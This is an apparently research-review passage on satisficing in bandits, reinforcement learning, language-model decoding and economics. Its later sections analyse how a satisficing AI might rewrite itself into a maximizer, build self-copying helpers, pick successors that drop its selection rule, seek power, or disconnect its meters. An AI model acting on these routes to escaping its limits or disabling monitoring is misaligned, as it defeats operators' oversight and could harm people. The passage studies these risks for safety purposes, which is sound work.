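3. It keeps using the option until the lower confidence limit on its average reward falls below the target, and then starts a new round.

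If some option beats the target, SELECT's expected satisficing regret stays below a constant, however many decisions the learner makes. The constant depends on the margin Δ by which the best option beats the target. Feng and colleagues prove that no method can avoid satisficing regret that grows in proportion to K/Δ, so halving the margin doubles this unavoidable regret. If no option beats the target, SELECT keeps the ordinary regret bound of the algorithm it started from.

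*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) comes closer to accepting the first good option, with a learner that aims for the first action whose reward is within ε of the best. The bound on its regret depends on the probability that an action is this good rather than on the number of actions. For 10,000 decisions, the bound's main term is about four times as large when 1% of actions are good enough as when 10% are. The learner also accepts a loss of up to ε per decision.

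*On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) shows that a single change in the rewards, at an unknown time, is enough to lose the constant bound. If T decisions are divided into L periods with fixed rewards, and L is at least 2, the best achievable satisficing regret grows like L × log T. If the times of the changes were known in advance, the learner could restart at each one, and its regret would depend only on L. The constant bound also survives if one option always beats the target and no acceptable option ever becomes unacceptable. Neither exception is likely to apply in full to a power grid, because its conditions change with the seasons.

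### A target that nothing can reach

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a simple rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing. It always picks the option with the highest value of

(share of past trials) × (average reward so far − target)

When an option beats the target, using it more raises its value, so the learner settles on it. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) proved that if at least one option beats the target, the learner eventually picks only acceptable options.

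When every option averages below the target, the same formula favours options with few trials. If the target is 0.6, an option with an average of 0.5 and 80% of the trials has a value of −0.08, and one with an average of 0.3 and 20% of the trials has a value of −0.06, so the learner picks the worse option. In the long run, each option's share of the trials becomes proportional to 1/(target − average reward). With a target of 1 and two options averaging 0.9 and 0.5, the worse option ends up with a sixth of the trials.

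Shinriki and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations with eight options, each paying out with a random probability. With the target halfway between the best and second-best options, the rule had less regret than SAT-UCB+, an earlier satisficing method. With the target at 1.0, the rule kept exploring and its regret grew linearly. A version that lowers an excessive target as evidence comes in had less regret than SAT-UCB+ in both settings. The proof that regret stays finite for a fixed target doesn't directly apply to a moving one.

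A learner with an unreachable target explores endlessly. In a simulation this wastes reward, but on a real grid each trial is a week in which people live with the plan, and any trial could do hidden harm. An unreachable target is therefore a safety problem, and a learner needs a cap on trials for the same reason that a satisficer needs a cap on draws.

### Satisficing over sequences of actions

*Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, by Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, extends the constant bound to Markov decision processes. Its learner, SAT-RL, collects samples of every action in every state, estimates a model of the process, and computes the best policy in that model. If the policy's average reward reaches the target, the learner uses it for a while. Otherwise it collects more samples. If a policy above the target exists, the expected satisficing regret stays below a constant. One term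 in that constant quadruples when the margin between the best policy and the target halves.

SAT-RL has a satisficing goal but computes a maximizing policy. The target only determines whether exploration continues, so a low target does not protect against a flawed reward. According to a footnote, the computation could in practice stop as soon as it finds a policy that is certain to beat the target. This is closer to accepting the first good option, but the search still follows a fixed method that moves toward the optimum.

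*Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner whose behavior can range from random to greedy. In each state, it aims for an action that requires as little information as possible about the true values of the actions, while keeping the average squared loss within a tolerance. With an unlimited tolerance, it picks uniformly among all the actions, and with zero tolerance, it takes the best action under its current guess. The designer sets the tolerance indirectly, through a single parameter that has to be tuned for each problem. The method is meant to save learning effort, and it doesn't cap how likely a whole sequence of actions can become.

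### Targets in language-model decoding

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models. Its method, SITAlign, adjusts the probabilities of the next token so that answers score as high as possible on one measure, such as helpfulness, while a second measure, such as harmlessness, stays above a threshold. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

The team tested whether a threshold is enough by generating 20 answers to each prompt with a small model, Zephyr-7B-β, and scoring their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. In the main experiment, they set the threshold so that answers would win or tie on harmlessness half the time against the baseline model. SITAlign improved the helpfulness win-or-tie rate by 22.3% over a method that maximizes a weighted mix of the two scores.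 The improvement was about 10% in a similar test with humor as the second measure. The weighted mix did better on the second measure, and raising SITAlign's threshold lowered its helpfulness.

SITAlign maximizes helpfulness subject to limits rather than accepting the first answer that is good enough, much like an operator who picks the verified plan with the highest savings. Its threshold also applies to an average over possible next tokens, so single answers can fall below it.

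## Satisficing in economics and psychology, and whether it reduces to optimization

Satisficing began as an account of how people choose. Many economists replied that a person who takes the first good enough option is still maximizing, once we count the time and effort of looking for a better one or describe the person's preferences differently. The dispute matters for safety because, if a satisficer is just a maximizer that finds searching hard, it stays mild only until searching becomes easy.

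### Simon's house seller

Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that a person knows every option and its consequences, can rank all the outcomes, and can calculate which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler process in which an outcome is satisfactory if it meets the person's aspiration level, the lowest result they will accept, and unsatisfactory otherwise.

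One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or reject each before seeing the next, so the seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000. A critic could object that $16,000 and $25,000 would both satisfy this seller, who would obviously prefer $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at once, and that extra money may matter much less once the price is high enough.

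Satisficing can greatly reduce the effort of searching. Simon tried it on two chess positions. Looking ahead eight moves for each player gives about 10^24 legal sequences, but by searching only for a clearly winning position, he could cut the number examined to fewer than 100.

Many choices also involve several goals with no common unit, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. A satisficer can set a separate minimum for each without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

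The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so in the long run a few options pass. A person can also keep the level where it is and look for new options. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to limit themselves to the choices given and tried to invent safer ones.

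Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in a second paper, in 1956, on the environment in which an organism chooses. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. The 1956 paper shows that an organism with very limited abilities can keep itself fed by following a simple rule that suits its environment. For illustration, suppose an animal can visit 100 places a day and eats at the first one that has food. If 5% of places have food, it goes hungry on 0.6% of days. If only 1% do, the same rule leaves it hungry on 37% of days.

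### A threshold set by the cost of searching

Simon himself showed how a threshold can be optimal. In an appendix, he worked out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the probability of each offer. This price equals the average price the seller can expect after refusing today's offer and choosing optimally from then on.

Suppose one offer arrives each day, anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000 with equal probability, and the seller must sell by the third day. On the third day, the seller takes any offer, which averages $15,000. On the second day, the seller should accept anything above $15,000, which gives an average sale price of $16,250. So on the first day, the seller should accept anything above $16,250.

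In *Satisficing*, a review of more than 60 years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) credit George Stigler with making search a popular topic in economics in 1961. Later researchers often found that the best strategy is to keep searching until an option reaches a fixed threshold.

The threshold follows from the cost of a draw. Suppose that there is no deadline, each draw costs c, and the searcher has an option worth z. Another draw is worthwhile if the average improvement on z, counting draws that don't beat z as zero, is more than c. The best threshold is the z at which the two are equal. If options are uniform between 0 and 1, a draw beats z with probability 1 − z and then improves on it by (1 − z)/2 on average, so

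(1 − z)²/2 = c, which gives z = 1 − √(2c)

| Cost per draw | Best threshold | Average number of draws | Average value accepted | Average value minus search costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The threshold stays the same throughout the search because each failure leaves the searcher in the same position as at the start. A deadline changes this, as it did for the house seller.

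This is a good argument that satisficing and maximizing differ only in degree when the searcher sets the threshold optimally. As each draw uses fewer resources, the threshold rises toward the best possible value, and the number of draws, which is also the satisficer's ratio bound, grows without limit.

In the grid example, drawing and checking a plan by computer may cost almost nothing. An operator who counted only that cost would set a savings target so high that almost no plan reached it, and the limit on hidden harm would be useless. But with the earlier figures, each extra draw can also add £2,000 to the expected hidden harm. If the operator counts this as the cost of a draw, the best target is £391,000, which 2% of plans reach. This is the same answer as for the best quantilizer, and cheaper computing can't raise the target. Counting the harm as a cost therefore keeps an optimizing satisficer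 mild.

### A utility with two levels

A satisficer with a fixed target also maximizes a utility function, a numerical measure of how much someone values each outcome. This function assigns 1 to every outcome that reaches the target and 0 to every other outcome. If the outcomes are certain, every acceptable option has the highest possible utility, so choosing the first acceptable option maximizes utility.

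When outcomes are uncertain, an option's average utility is its probability of reaching the target. Artinger and colleagues trace this model to Karl Borch, who in 1968 described a decision maker trying to minimize the probability of bankruptcy.

Suppose a business needs £100,000 to survive. Plan A brings in £90,000 for certain, and plan B has a 10% chance of bringing in £100,000 and otherwise brings in nothing. The two-level utility favours plan B, which has an expected utility of 0.1, compared with 0 for plan A. This is sensible if £90,000 is useless to a bankrupt business, but not if the owner could keep the money.

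Diecidue and van de Ven proposed a less extreme version that keeps an ordinary utility function but adds a bonus for reaching the target and a penalty for missing it. If the owner otherwise values money in proportion to its amount, plan B is better only if the bonus and the penalty together are worth more than £800,000.

The two-level utility accurately describes Simon's seller only while the seller sees one offer at a time. It makes the seller indifferent between $16,000 and $25,000, but a real seller with both offers in hand would take the larger one. When outcomes are uncertain, maximizing also takes more effort than satisficing. A person who maximizes the probability of success has to compare all the options, even if many of them are very likely to succeed, while Simon's satisficer would stop at the first of those.

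The economists Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson combine the two rules in a procedure that first applies a satisficing test and then maximizes among the options that pass. An operator who verifies grid plans against a specification and then runs the verified plan with the highest savings does much the same.

### Choosing from a list

Economists usually judge whether choices are rational by their consistency. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, asked what consistency means when a person sees the options in order. Their satisficer takes the first option that meets a fixed threshold, or the last option on the list if none does.

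Their main condition is partition independence. If a person splits a list in two, chooses from each part, and then chooses between the two winners, they should end up with the same option as if they had chosen from the whole list. Suppose the target is £300,000 and the listed plans save £200,000, £400,000, £900,000 and £100,000, in that order. The satisficer takes the £400,000 plan. Splitting the list in the middle makes the £400,000 and £900,000 plans the winners, and the satisficer again takes the £400,000 plan because it comes first.

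Rubinstein and Salant prove that this condition holds exactly when removing an option the person did not choose never changes the choice. They also prove that any rule meeting it amounts to ranking the options, possibly with ties, and taking either the first or the last of those tied for best. The satisficer's ranking has just two levels, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The satisficer takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option if none is satisfactory.

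An observer who doesn't know the order in which a satisficer considers options can't easily tell the satisficer from a maximizer. Rubinstein and Salant show that the options a satisficer would choose from each set under at least one order satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of rational choice. Under this axiom, if a person could choose A from one set that also contains B, and could choose B from another set that also contains A, then the person could also choose A from the second set.

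The result is correct, but it provides little assurance of safety, because the consistency conditions allow any ranking, including one that puts a harmful plan first.

The result also covers only fixed thresholds, but Simon's seller adjusts the threshold. Suppose the seller starts at $18,000 and comes down by $1,000 after each refusal. The offers, in order, are $15,000, $13,000, $16,000 and $19,000. The seller refuses the first two and accepts $16,000. Without the $15,000 offer, the seller would still have been asking $17,000 when the $16,000 offer came. The seller would have refused it and sold for $19,000. Removing a refused offer changes the sale, so no fixed ranking of the offers explains this behaviour.

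### The cost of deciding how to decide

Working out the best threshold takes effort, so a person who wanted to optimize everything would first have to decide how much effort to put into it, and before that, how much effort to put into that decision. Artinger and colleagues cite the economist John Conlisk for this infinite regress.

The regress is a strong objection to the idea that people optimize at every level, since at some level they have to stop and follow a habit or a rule of thumb. But it doesn't rule out an optimal threshold at the bottom level, and it doesn't show that any particular rule of thumb is good. Simon accepted that people may have a hierarchy of rational mechanisms, in which one adjusts the aspiration level that another uses. He asked only that theorists make clear which level they are discussing.

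### When the odds are unknown

Calculating the optimal threshold also requires information that people rarely have. Simon pointed out that his seller would need nearly complete knowledge of the probabilities of future offers.

A searcher who misjudges the range of options can do badly. Suppose that each draw reduces the payoff by 0.02 and the searcher, expecting options uniform between 0 and 1, sets the threshold at 0.8. If the options actually go no higher than 0.7, the search never ends and the losses keep growing. If they go up to 2, the searcher stops too early and gets about 1.37 on average after subtracting the losses from drawing, compared with 1.72 under the best rule. Simon's seller avoids the endless search by starting with a high threshold, watching the offers and adjusting, which Simon called "a more bumbling kind of rationality".

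Used-car dealers do something similar. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of online prices in which nearly all dealers started with a high price, held it for a fixed period, and then lowered it, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. A dealer may therefore have two nearly identical cars at different prices if one has been for sale longer. An equilibrium model, which assumes that dealers optimize, fitted the average price and the spread of prices across the market, but only the simple rule predicted how individual dealers changed their prices. So treating satisficing as optimization may work for a market as a whole even when it fails for individual sellers.

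Artinger and colleagues argue that reducing satisficing to optimization is appropriate under risk, where people know the options, the possible outcomes and the probabilities. Under uncertainty, nobody can list the outcomes in advance, so there is no best choice to calculate. They use the statistician Leonard Savage's example of planning a picnic, where something may happen that nobody thought of. Hidden harm, such as the cold homes in the grid example, is uncertainty in this sense.

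Some problems with unknown odds still have an optimal rule. Suppose an employer interviews candidates in random order, can only rank them against each other, and must accept or reject each one on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the top candidate, the employer should pass over the first 37% and then take the first who beats all of them. This is satisficing with a threshold learned from experience. The rule is optimal only if the employer knows how many candidates there are and cares only about hiring the best one. Artinger and colleagues report that other goals, such as a high average quality, call for a shorter search.

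Another approach is minimax regret, which picks the method whose worst possible loss, compared with the ideal choice, is smallest. It requires no probabilities. Suppose a person has to choose among flats, each worth between 0 and 1:

- Picking a flat without looking could lose the whole 1.
- Evaluating every flat fully finds the best one, but suppose it costs 0.7.
- Checking only whether each flat reaches a target t is cheaper. Suppose it costs 0.1.

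With a target of t, the loss is at most 1 − t if a flat passes. If none passes, the person takes any of them and loses at most t. The best target is therefore 0.5, and the worst total loss is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, the lowest of the three methods. So satisficing can be the best method even without any probabilities, but maximizing would again be better if full evaluation added less than 0.6 to the loss.

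### When simple rules predict better

Artinger and colleagues also make a statistical argument for simple rules. The average squared error of a prediction is the sum of three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is a method's systematic error, and variance is the error from estimating its settings from a limited sample. A simple rule may have more bias than a complex one, but it has few settings to estimate, so its total error can be lower.

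DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal found that dividing money equally among 25 assets did better than a standard optimization method unless the method had about 250 years of stock data. For 50 assets, it needed about 500 years. This is good evidence that optimizing with poor estimates can be worse than not optimizing. It is weaker evidence for satisficing, because an equal split has no target and involves no search, as Artinger and colleagues acknowledge.

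Other evidence concerns targets directly. Businesses often predict that a customer will buy again if the last purchase was recent enough. Across 60 datasets, this rule beat machine learning methods that used much more information. The review cites several studies by its own authors, including this one and the used-car study. Şimşek and Buckmann found in 63 datasets that simple rules did well when data were scarce, but their advantage disappeared as the samples grew. So more data, like easier search, weakens the case for satisficing.

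### How people search

Final choices alone can't show whether people satisfice, because almost any choice could be the first good enough option a person saw if the search order is unknown. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) therefore designed the experiments in *Search and Satisficing* to also record which options people selected while they searched.

Students at New York University chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts. Each amount was written out in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions, so finding its value took some work. The values averaged about $4, with most small and a few large, and the students saw a graph of the distribution beforehand. In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit, and each received $10 plus the value of two of their choices, picked at random.

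Students missed the best option almost 38% of the time and lost $3.12 on average, or 17% of the maximum. The table gives the results by type of list. The stopping level is the estimated value at which students stopped looking.

| Options | Operations per option | Missed the best option | Average loss | Estimated stopping level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $0.41 | $10.05 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $1.10 | $11.73 |
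| 40 | 3 | 29% | $2.30 | $16.38 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $1.69 | $8.41 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | $4.00 | $8.39 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | $7.12 | $10.39 |

A second experiment paid 76 students for whichever option they had selected at a random, unannounced moment within two minutes, so they had a reason to always keep the best option found so far selected. For 68 of them, switches led to higher values much more consistently than random switching would, which suggests that they worked out the options one at a time. Students who found a high value straight away stopped quickly, and those who didn't kept searching, so they were stopping when they found a high enough value, not after a fixed time.

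Caplin and colleagues also tested whether students had looked at every option but made mistakes in arithmetic. On the hardest lists, this explanation predicted that they would miss the best option 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time.

An optimal searcher also stops at a threshold, so only the level of the threshold in these experiments is evidence about whether satisficing reduces to optimization. As the theory predicts, students stopped at lower values when each option took more work to evaluate. But they also stopped at higher values when the list was longer, and the optimal threshold doesn't depend on the list's length. For a student who values money in proportion to its amount, stopping at $10.05 is optimal if the effort of evaluating an option is as bad as losing about 32 cents, while stopping at $16.38 is optimal if it is as bad as losing about 6 cents, yet the sums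 were equally hard in both cases.

The theory also predicts that the threshold should fall in the second experiment, because later selections were less likely to count, but Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that it did. They suggest that students may have been using a rule of thumb from everyday life, where searching further through a large set teaches people what is available.

The order of search mattered too. In the second experiment, 53% of students tended to search from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure, and found that people looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices. People were good at picking the best of the options they had seen, and their stopping rule combined features of optimal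 search and satisficing.

Chess, which Simon used as an example, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, examined hundreds of millions of moves by highly experienced players. In their model, people misjudge the value of complex options, so satisficing and maximizing lead to different predictions about how complexity affects choice. The players' moves matched the predictions for satisficing.

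Practice seems to bring people closer to the optimum. Artinger and colleagues cite several studies in which people who could learn from experience came close to an optimal stopping rule. An operator who picks a grid plan every week and sees the savings gets that kind of practice, but would learn much faster about savings than about rare hidden harms.

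## Whether a satisficer will build a maximizer

One of the verified grid plans might replace the operator's selection rule with software that always runs the plan with the highest forecast savings. Such a plan passes verification if it keeps every line within its limits this week. It also meets any savings target the grid can reach, so a satisficer would have no reason to reject it.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that agents able to rewrite themselves will often do something like this. His satisficer is an agent that is content once its expected score reaches a target. If the score is the number of paperclips and the target is 9, the agent is content when it is 90% sure that it has built ten. The argument goes as follows:

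1. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes takes a different one. The expected score is therefore at least as high with a maximizer in charge as with a satisficer.
2. If the satisficer has some strategy that reaches its target, a maximizer with the same score function will reach the target too.
3. The strategy may be complicated, but an agent that can edit its own program may find it simple to turn itself into a maximizer.
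4. Turning into a maximizer is then the easier way to reach the target.

Armstrong concluded that, unless designers write very good rules against this, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

He allows one exception to the first step, where other agents penalize an agent specifically for being a maximizer. A commenter suggested that a satisficer might prefer modest demands because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. But a maximizer that foresaw the opposition would also make modest demands, so the exception applies only if others penalize the agent for being a maximizer regardless of how it behaves.

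The first two steps show that becoming a maximizer is an acceptable option for a satisficer, but not that the satisficer will choose it, because a target doesn't determine which acceptable option an agent picks. Its choice depends on the third step, a claim about the order in which the agent searches its options. An agent that tries simple changes to its own program before complicated strategies may find the maximizer early. A satisficer that draws its options at random finds it on each draw only with the probability that the base distribution gives it.

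### A game show with a target of 9

Another commenter gave an example in which staying a satisficer fails and becoming a maximizer succeeds. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns that down, she gets 10.

If Sally is still a satisficer when she wins, she takes the 9, because it meets her target. Her expected score before the toss is then ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would take the 10 instead, for an expected score of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally can reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

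The example works only if Sally's target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. If it were 8.5 or lower, she could stay as she is. If it were above 9, she could not reach it, because 9 is the best average available. The example also depends on her taking the first acceptable offer. If she flipped a coin to choose between the two offers, her average would be 8.75, still short of 9.

Sally only has to commit to refusing the first offer, which doesn't require becoming a maximizer in general. An agent that follows updateless decision theory makes such commitments automatically, because it chooses a complete strategy for every situation in advance and sticks to it. Armstrong concluded from this that an updateless satisficer would already behave like a maximizer, and that one with limited computing power might turn itself into a maximizer as a precaution. A commenter replied that an updateless satisficer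 stays closer to the original satisficer, because when several strategies reach the target, it still chooses among them in its old way. This seems right, since an updateless Sally with a target of 8.5 could take either offer, and only a target of 9 forces her to act as a maximizer would.

### Two ways to cap a score

Armstrong's post describes a satisficer both as an agent that is content with a certain expected score and as a maximizer with a bounded score. These are different agents. If U is the number of paperclips, the first tries to raise

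min(E[U], 9)

and the second tries to raise

E[min(U, 9)]

A commenter compared two agents on a gamble with a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips. The first agent is satisfied by a high enough expected number of paperclips, and the gamble's expected number is 10, which fully satisfies it. The second agent counts at most 9 paperclips in any outcome, so the gamble is worth almost nothing to it, and it would rather make 9 paperclips for certain.

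For the second agent, the game show gives no reason to change.

| What Sally does if she wins the toss | Expected paperclips | Cap on the expected score | Expected value of the capped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Refuses the 9 and gets 10 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 |

An agent with a capped score would also avoid becoming an uncapped paperclip maximizer in any situation with gambles like the one above, because the maximizer would take them.

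This answers the game-show example well, but the second agent is already a maximizer. If it is 99.9% sure that it has 9 paperclips, it can still gain up to 0.009 in expected score by becoming surer, and it prefers any plan that achieves this gain, however extreme, to doing nothing. Armstrong mentions an agent with a bounded score that obsessively counts the paperclips it already has.

Even if the agent can stop when the expected value of its capped score reaches, say, 8.9, turning into a maximizer of that score is still an acceptable option. Armstrong's inequality holds for any score, including a capped one, so the maximizer also reaches 8.9 if anything can. It would no longer make a trillion paperclips, but it might still go to great lengths to protect nine paperclips.

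### A helper that carries on

An agent that can't edit its own program can still build another agent. One commenter thought this was the more serious problem, since building a helper that gathers resources without limit is often a simple and effective way to reach a modest target. The helper keeps gathering resources after the satisficer stops.

The helper doesn't have to be a maximizer. Suppose the satisficer builds a machine that makes one paperclip and one copy of itself each day, and that every copy does the same. After four days the machines have made 15 paperclips, more than enough for a target of 9, and after 30 days they have made about a billion.

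Capping the score doesn't prevent a satisficer from building a maximizer. An agent that counts at most 9 paperclips is indifferent between an outcome with 9 and an outcome with a billion. The satisficer also never changes its own rule, so checking that its program is unchanged would find nothing wrong.

In the grid, the certificate for a weekly plan covers one week. A plan that installs new control software in every heat pump could save £461,000 this week and leave the software running for years. Armstrong agreed with a commenter that a rule against unleashing a maximizer "or something similar" is very tricky to write, since it has to define which machines count. Narrower rules are easier to write and check. For example, the specification could require that a plan install no software and that all its commands expire on Sunday night. These requirements would rule out some useful plans, but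 checking them doesn't depend on recognizing a maximizer.

### Quantilizers and their successors

A quantilizer can also build a maximizer, but its ratio bound limits the probability. If the base distribution builds one with probability 1 in a million, a 1% quantilizer does so with probability at most 1 in 10,000. With weekly choices, the cumulative limit is about 0.5% over a year and about 5% over ten years. This cumulative risk matters more than it would for a harm that lasts only a week, because later draws may not be able to undo the result.

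One in a million may also be too low an estimate. Grid operators regularly use optimization software, so a model that imitates them will often propose running some. Most of these programs solve one narrow problem and stop, but reviewers would have to tell them apart from software that keeps acting on its own. If the base distribution proposed the dangerous kind once in 1,000 draws, the 1% quantilizer's chance of choosing it could be as high as 10% a week.

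The ratio bound covers only the quantilizer's choices. A quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep its rule when it improves itself or builds a successor. For example, the operator's staff might propose new versions of the selection software and have the existing 1% quantilizer choose among them by forecast savings.

| What the new version does | Share of proposals | Average weekly saving |
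|---|---|---|
| Draws from the top 1% of plans, as now | 90% | £561,000 |
| Draws from the top 0.1% | 9% | £791,000 |
| Always runs the top plan | 1% | £1.2 million |

The proposals that always run the top plan make up the top 1%, so the 1% quantilizer picks one of them every time. A 10% quantilizer would pick one 10% of the time and the top-0.1% version otherwise, so it would never keep the existing rule. This stays within the ratio bound, which allows a proposal with a 1% share to become 100 times as likely. The risk limit doesn't help here because staff propose removing the rule far too often. An operator should therefore keep the selection rule out of the options and let people decide on changes to it.

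### Rules that can serve any goal

Armstrong's argument concerns one way of gaining more control than a task needs. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove a more general result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They illustrate it with Pac-Man, where the player can either be killed by a ghost right away or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple.

The three outcomes can be given the values 10, 5 and 0 in six different orders. Dying has the highest value in two of them, so a maximizer survives in the other four. A satisficer with a target of 3 chooses at random among acceptable outcomes. It always survives in the two cases where dying is worth 0. In the other four, dying and one of the fruits are both acceptable, and it picks each half the time. For the satisficer, death is therefore never more likely than survival, and it is less likely in two of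 the six cases.

The theorem generalizes this counting. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as dying and surviving. A decision rule takes some parameter, usually the values of the outcomes, and chooses an outcome. The rule is retargetable from A to B with multiplicity n if the following holds:

- For every parameter that makes A more likely than B, there are n ways to rearrange the values that each make B more likely than A.
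- The rearranged values are allowed as parameters.
- All the rearranged parameters differ from each other, including those that come from different starting points.

Then at least n times as many rearrangements of any given parameter favour B as favour A. The proof matches each rearrangement that favours A with n separate ones that favour B.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the conclusion holds for many rules when B contains n copies of A, including maximizing, minimizing, satisficing, taking the best of k uniform draws, and quantilizing from a uniform base distribution. B contains n copies of A when n different swaps of outcomes each turn A into a separate part of B without changing the set of available options. Another theorem covers any rule whose choices depend only on the options' expected values.

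An agent that survives, gathers resources or keeps control can usually reach many more outcomes than one that doesn't. So for most goals, these rules tend to select outcomes that require more power. If many outcomes are reachable only through a capable helper, this also suggests that a satisficer choosing uniformly among acceptable outcomes will often build such a helper.

The result also holds for minimizers and purely random choice, so the tendency comes from counting outcomes and weighting them equally, not from optimizing too hard. A base distribution that imitates cautious people breaks the symmetry, because swapping the values of two outcomes doesn't swap how likely people are to bring them about.

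Suppose the base distribution gives the ghost 98% and each fruit 1%, where the ghost stands for any outcome in which the agent gains no power. A 50% quantilizer then picks the ghost at least 96% of the time, however the three outcomes are ranked. With q = 1%, a fruit fills the whole pool whenever it has the highest value, so the quantilizer picks a fruit in four of the six possible rankings, as the maximizer does. A cautious base distribution therefore helps only while q is well above the probability it gives to outcomes that require power.

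The theorem also counts all rearrangements of a goal equally, including goals that nobody would set. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that people will build power-seeking AI, and list cases where the results are harmless or don't apply. The AI's goals may match human interests, its rule may not be retargetable, or it may be retargetable over its immediate actions but not over final outcomes. For example, a rule that always does the same thing isn't retargetable, but it is of little use.

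Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts in a room full of traps, and far more screens lie outside that room than inside it. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never finds the way out, so no reward can make it leave. An algorithm that explores well can learn to leave for most rewards. By this reasoning, tests on weak systems may show no tendency to seek power even if stronger systems built in the same way would have one.

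### Targets with a ceiling

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested bounding the target on both sides, so that the agent scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. Becoming a paperclip maximizer would overshoot that range, so the agent would rather stay as it is. Armstrong replied that such an agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function. He said the disagreement was about words, because satisficers by his definition tend to become maximizers, while satisficers by the commenter's definition are already maximizers.

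The ceiling still rules out the self-copying machine, because a billion paperclips is far outside the range, but only if the score counts everything that a helper produces for as long as it runs. The ceiling also covers only paperclips, so a helper that makes 10 paperclips and an unlimited number of staples meets the target.

Setting the range on the expected number is also a problem, because an agent can hit an average by mixing extremes. Suppose the grid operator asks for an average saving between £400,000 and £500,000 a week. An agent can save £450,000 on average by running the plan with the highest savings 37.5% of the time and the existing plan the rest of the time. The ratio bound of this mixture is 37,500, and if the plan with the highest savings is harmful, the mixture does harm in about three weeks out of eight. The operator could instead set the range on each week's actual saving,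 but an agent that maximized the probability of landing in the range would take extreme measures to raise that probability by a fraction of a percent.

Requiring the agent to stay satisfied in the future has a drawback too. Armstrong noted that an agent forbidden to let its expected score fall below the target could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, since an estimate can't fall if no new information arrives. A grid agent with this rule, for example, would have a reason to disconnect the meters.

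Another suggestion in the discussion was to give the agent targets for many things at once. Armstrong replied that two targets, N₁ for a score U₁ and N₂ for a score U₂, can be combined into one by asking for an expected value of at least zero for

min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)

so an agent with several targets is still a satisficer with one. The commenter answered that more targets make it harder to neglect the things that nobody listed, since an unlisted value is more likely to depend on a listed one. A limit on complaints from households, for instance, might exclude many of the plans that leave homes cold, even though nobody thought of indoor temperature. This is a reason to set more targets, but it doesn't stop the agent from building a helper to meet them all.

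### Steering toward a target set

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents an agent whose task is to bring the expected totals of several measurements into a chosen region, called an aspiration set. For example, a shopper who wants ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most €1 each has an aspiration set. The agent never combines the measurements into a single score, and the task doesn't reward it for moving the expected totals further once they are inside the set.

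Before starting, the agent computes a few reference policies whose expected totals surround a point in the set. With one measurement, these can be the policies with the highest and lowest expected totals. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a candidate action by any criterion the designer likes, and further candidates whose results lie in other directions from the target.
2. For each candidate, it shifts the current target set, and shrinks it if necessary, until the set contains only totals that are still reachable after that action.
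3. It finds probabilities for the candidates that keep the average result inside the current target set, while making the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
4. It draws an action, observes what happens, and adjusts the target for the new situation so that the average over all possible results still fits.

If the model of the environment is correct and the original target is reachable, the expected totals end up inside the target set.

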